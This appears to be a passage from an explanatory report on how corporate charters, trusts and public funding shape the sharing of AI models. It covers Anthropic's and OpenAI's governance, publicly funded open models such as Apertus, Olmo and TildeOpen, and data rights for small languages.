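Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, a type of company under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed.

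A public-benefit charter protects directors who choose to share something unprofitable. They seldom need it, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to decide what is good for business. Nvidia, for example, funds open-weight models without such a charter.

Another unusual feature of Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. They could pick directors who want to publish more or directors who think publishing is dangerous. Anthropic's public description of the trust does not commit the company to releasing models or tools.

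When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 per cent of the new corporation and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors who decide questions of safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can stop a release on those grounds. These terms make it easier to justify holding a model back than giving one away. The foundation also promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. That money could pay directly for public goods that no company would fund.

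OpenAI's history is a reason to expect little from a charter. In its 2015 founding certificate, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In 2020, while still controlled by its non-profit, it sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights secret. The words "when applicable" left the decision about what to open source to the people who also had to raise money for the next model.

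OpenAI's commercial contract with Microsoft may have affected openness more. On 28 October 2025, the two companies announced new terms and said that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. The old agreement had not blocked every release, since OpenAI had published gpt-oss that August, but the announcement implies that the agreement had imposed some limit.

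Neither company's sharing can be clearly traced to its legal form, because MCP, Petri and gpt-oss all had commercial reasons behind them. Better evidence would be a record of directors giving up a measurable profit to share something and citing the charter's purpose as their reason.

### What public money buys

Public bodies and charities can pay for things that earn nothing, but their budgets are small by the standards of the industry.

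| Programme | Money or computing | What others get |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | About CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, plus time on a national supercomputer | Apertus, with its data and code |
| Ai2 and partners | $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia, over five years | Olmo and other models, with data, code and saved stages of training |
| US National AI Research Resource | A pilot since 2024; planners had asked for $2.6 billion over six years | Computing time, data and software for researchers |
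| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme | Shared public machines, including Jupiter in Germany with about 24,000 AI chips | Computing time for researchers and firms |

The grants for Ai2's work come to about $30 million a year, while Nvidia plans to spend an average of $5.2 billion a year on its own open models. Nvidia's contribution to Ai2 also fits the complement strategy, since researchers who build on Olmo need processors. Several companies likewise give chips or cloud credits to the American research resource. These donations cost them less than the list price and introduce researchers to their products.

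The Swiss team trained the largest Apertus model of 2025, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 and K2.5 together, and would cost around $9 million at $2 per processor-hour. In the team's own comparisons, the basic model was about level with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. K2.5 was much stronger than Apertus, but computing for the main training run explains little of the gap between them. Moonshot had a more efficient design and did far more of the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. The Swiss team also left out text from websites that had refused permission for AI training, including text it had collected before they refused.

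Public machines are, in theory, large enough to train larger models. If each of Jupiter's 24,000 chips did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, together they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about four months. But hundreds of research groups share the machine, and no government has reserved one for a single model for that long. The EU announced a plan in 2025 for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would make such a run much easier to schedule. SB 53 also called for a plan for a public computing cluster in California, but did not provide the money to build it.

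These projects mostly add material that companies keep to themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the October version, reports that every training dataset is public and that a spreadsheet identifies the exact version of each. The team also published its training and evaluation code and the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions. Anyone can use the weights under the Apache licence after agreeing to an acceptable-use policy. A rival could copy the whole training process, which is the purpose of the Swiss project but would be a serious loss for Moonshot or Meta.

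The complete record makes some research possible for the first time, such as tracing a model's mistake to a particular document. Other public projects can also use it to learn what works, so a team in another country does not have to repeat the failed experiments.

Small languages are another gap. If 50,000 people speak a language and a tenth of them would each pay $20 a year for a good model of it, the income is $100,000, less than the cost of one engineer. Large developers include many languages in their models, but usually with far less text than they use for English, so the results are worse. The Latvian company Tilde built its 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen model to treat European languages more evenly. It trained the model on a public supercomputer in Finland, using time it won in an EU competition. *Apertus* also covers over a thousand languages, and AIAL's list includes a model from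 Poland's digital ministry.

Legal limits on data affect these projects too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) acknowledges that some of its web text may be copyrighted. Tilde filtered out blacklisted websites and showed the model each document at most 2.5 times on average, to make the model less likely to repeat text word for word. For a language with few books and websites, such limits leave even less training data, so somebody has to pay people to record and write new material.

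The people who supply training data may not want it to become a public good. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so outsiders cannot simply take the data and sell the speakers a product built from it.
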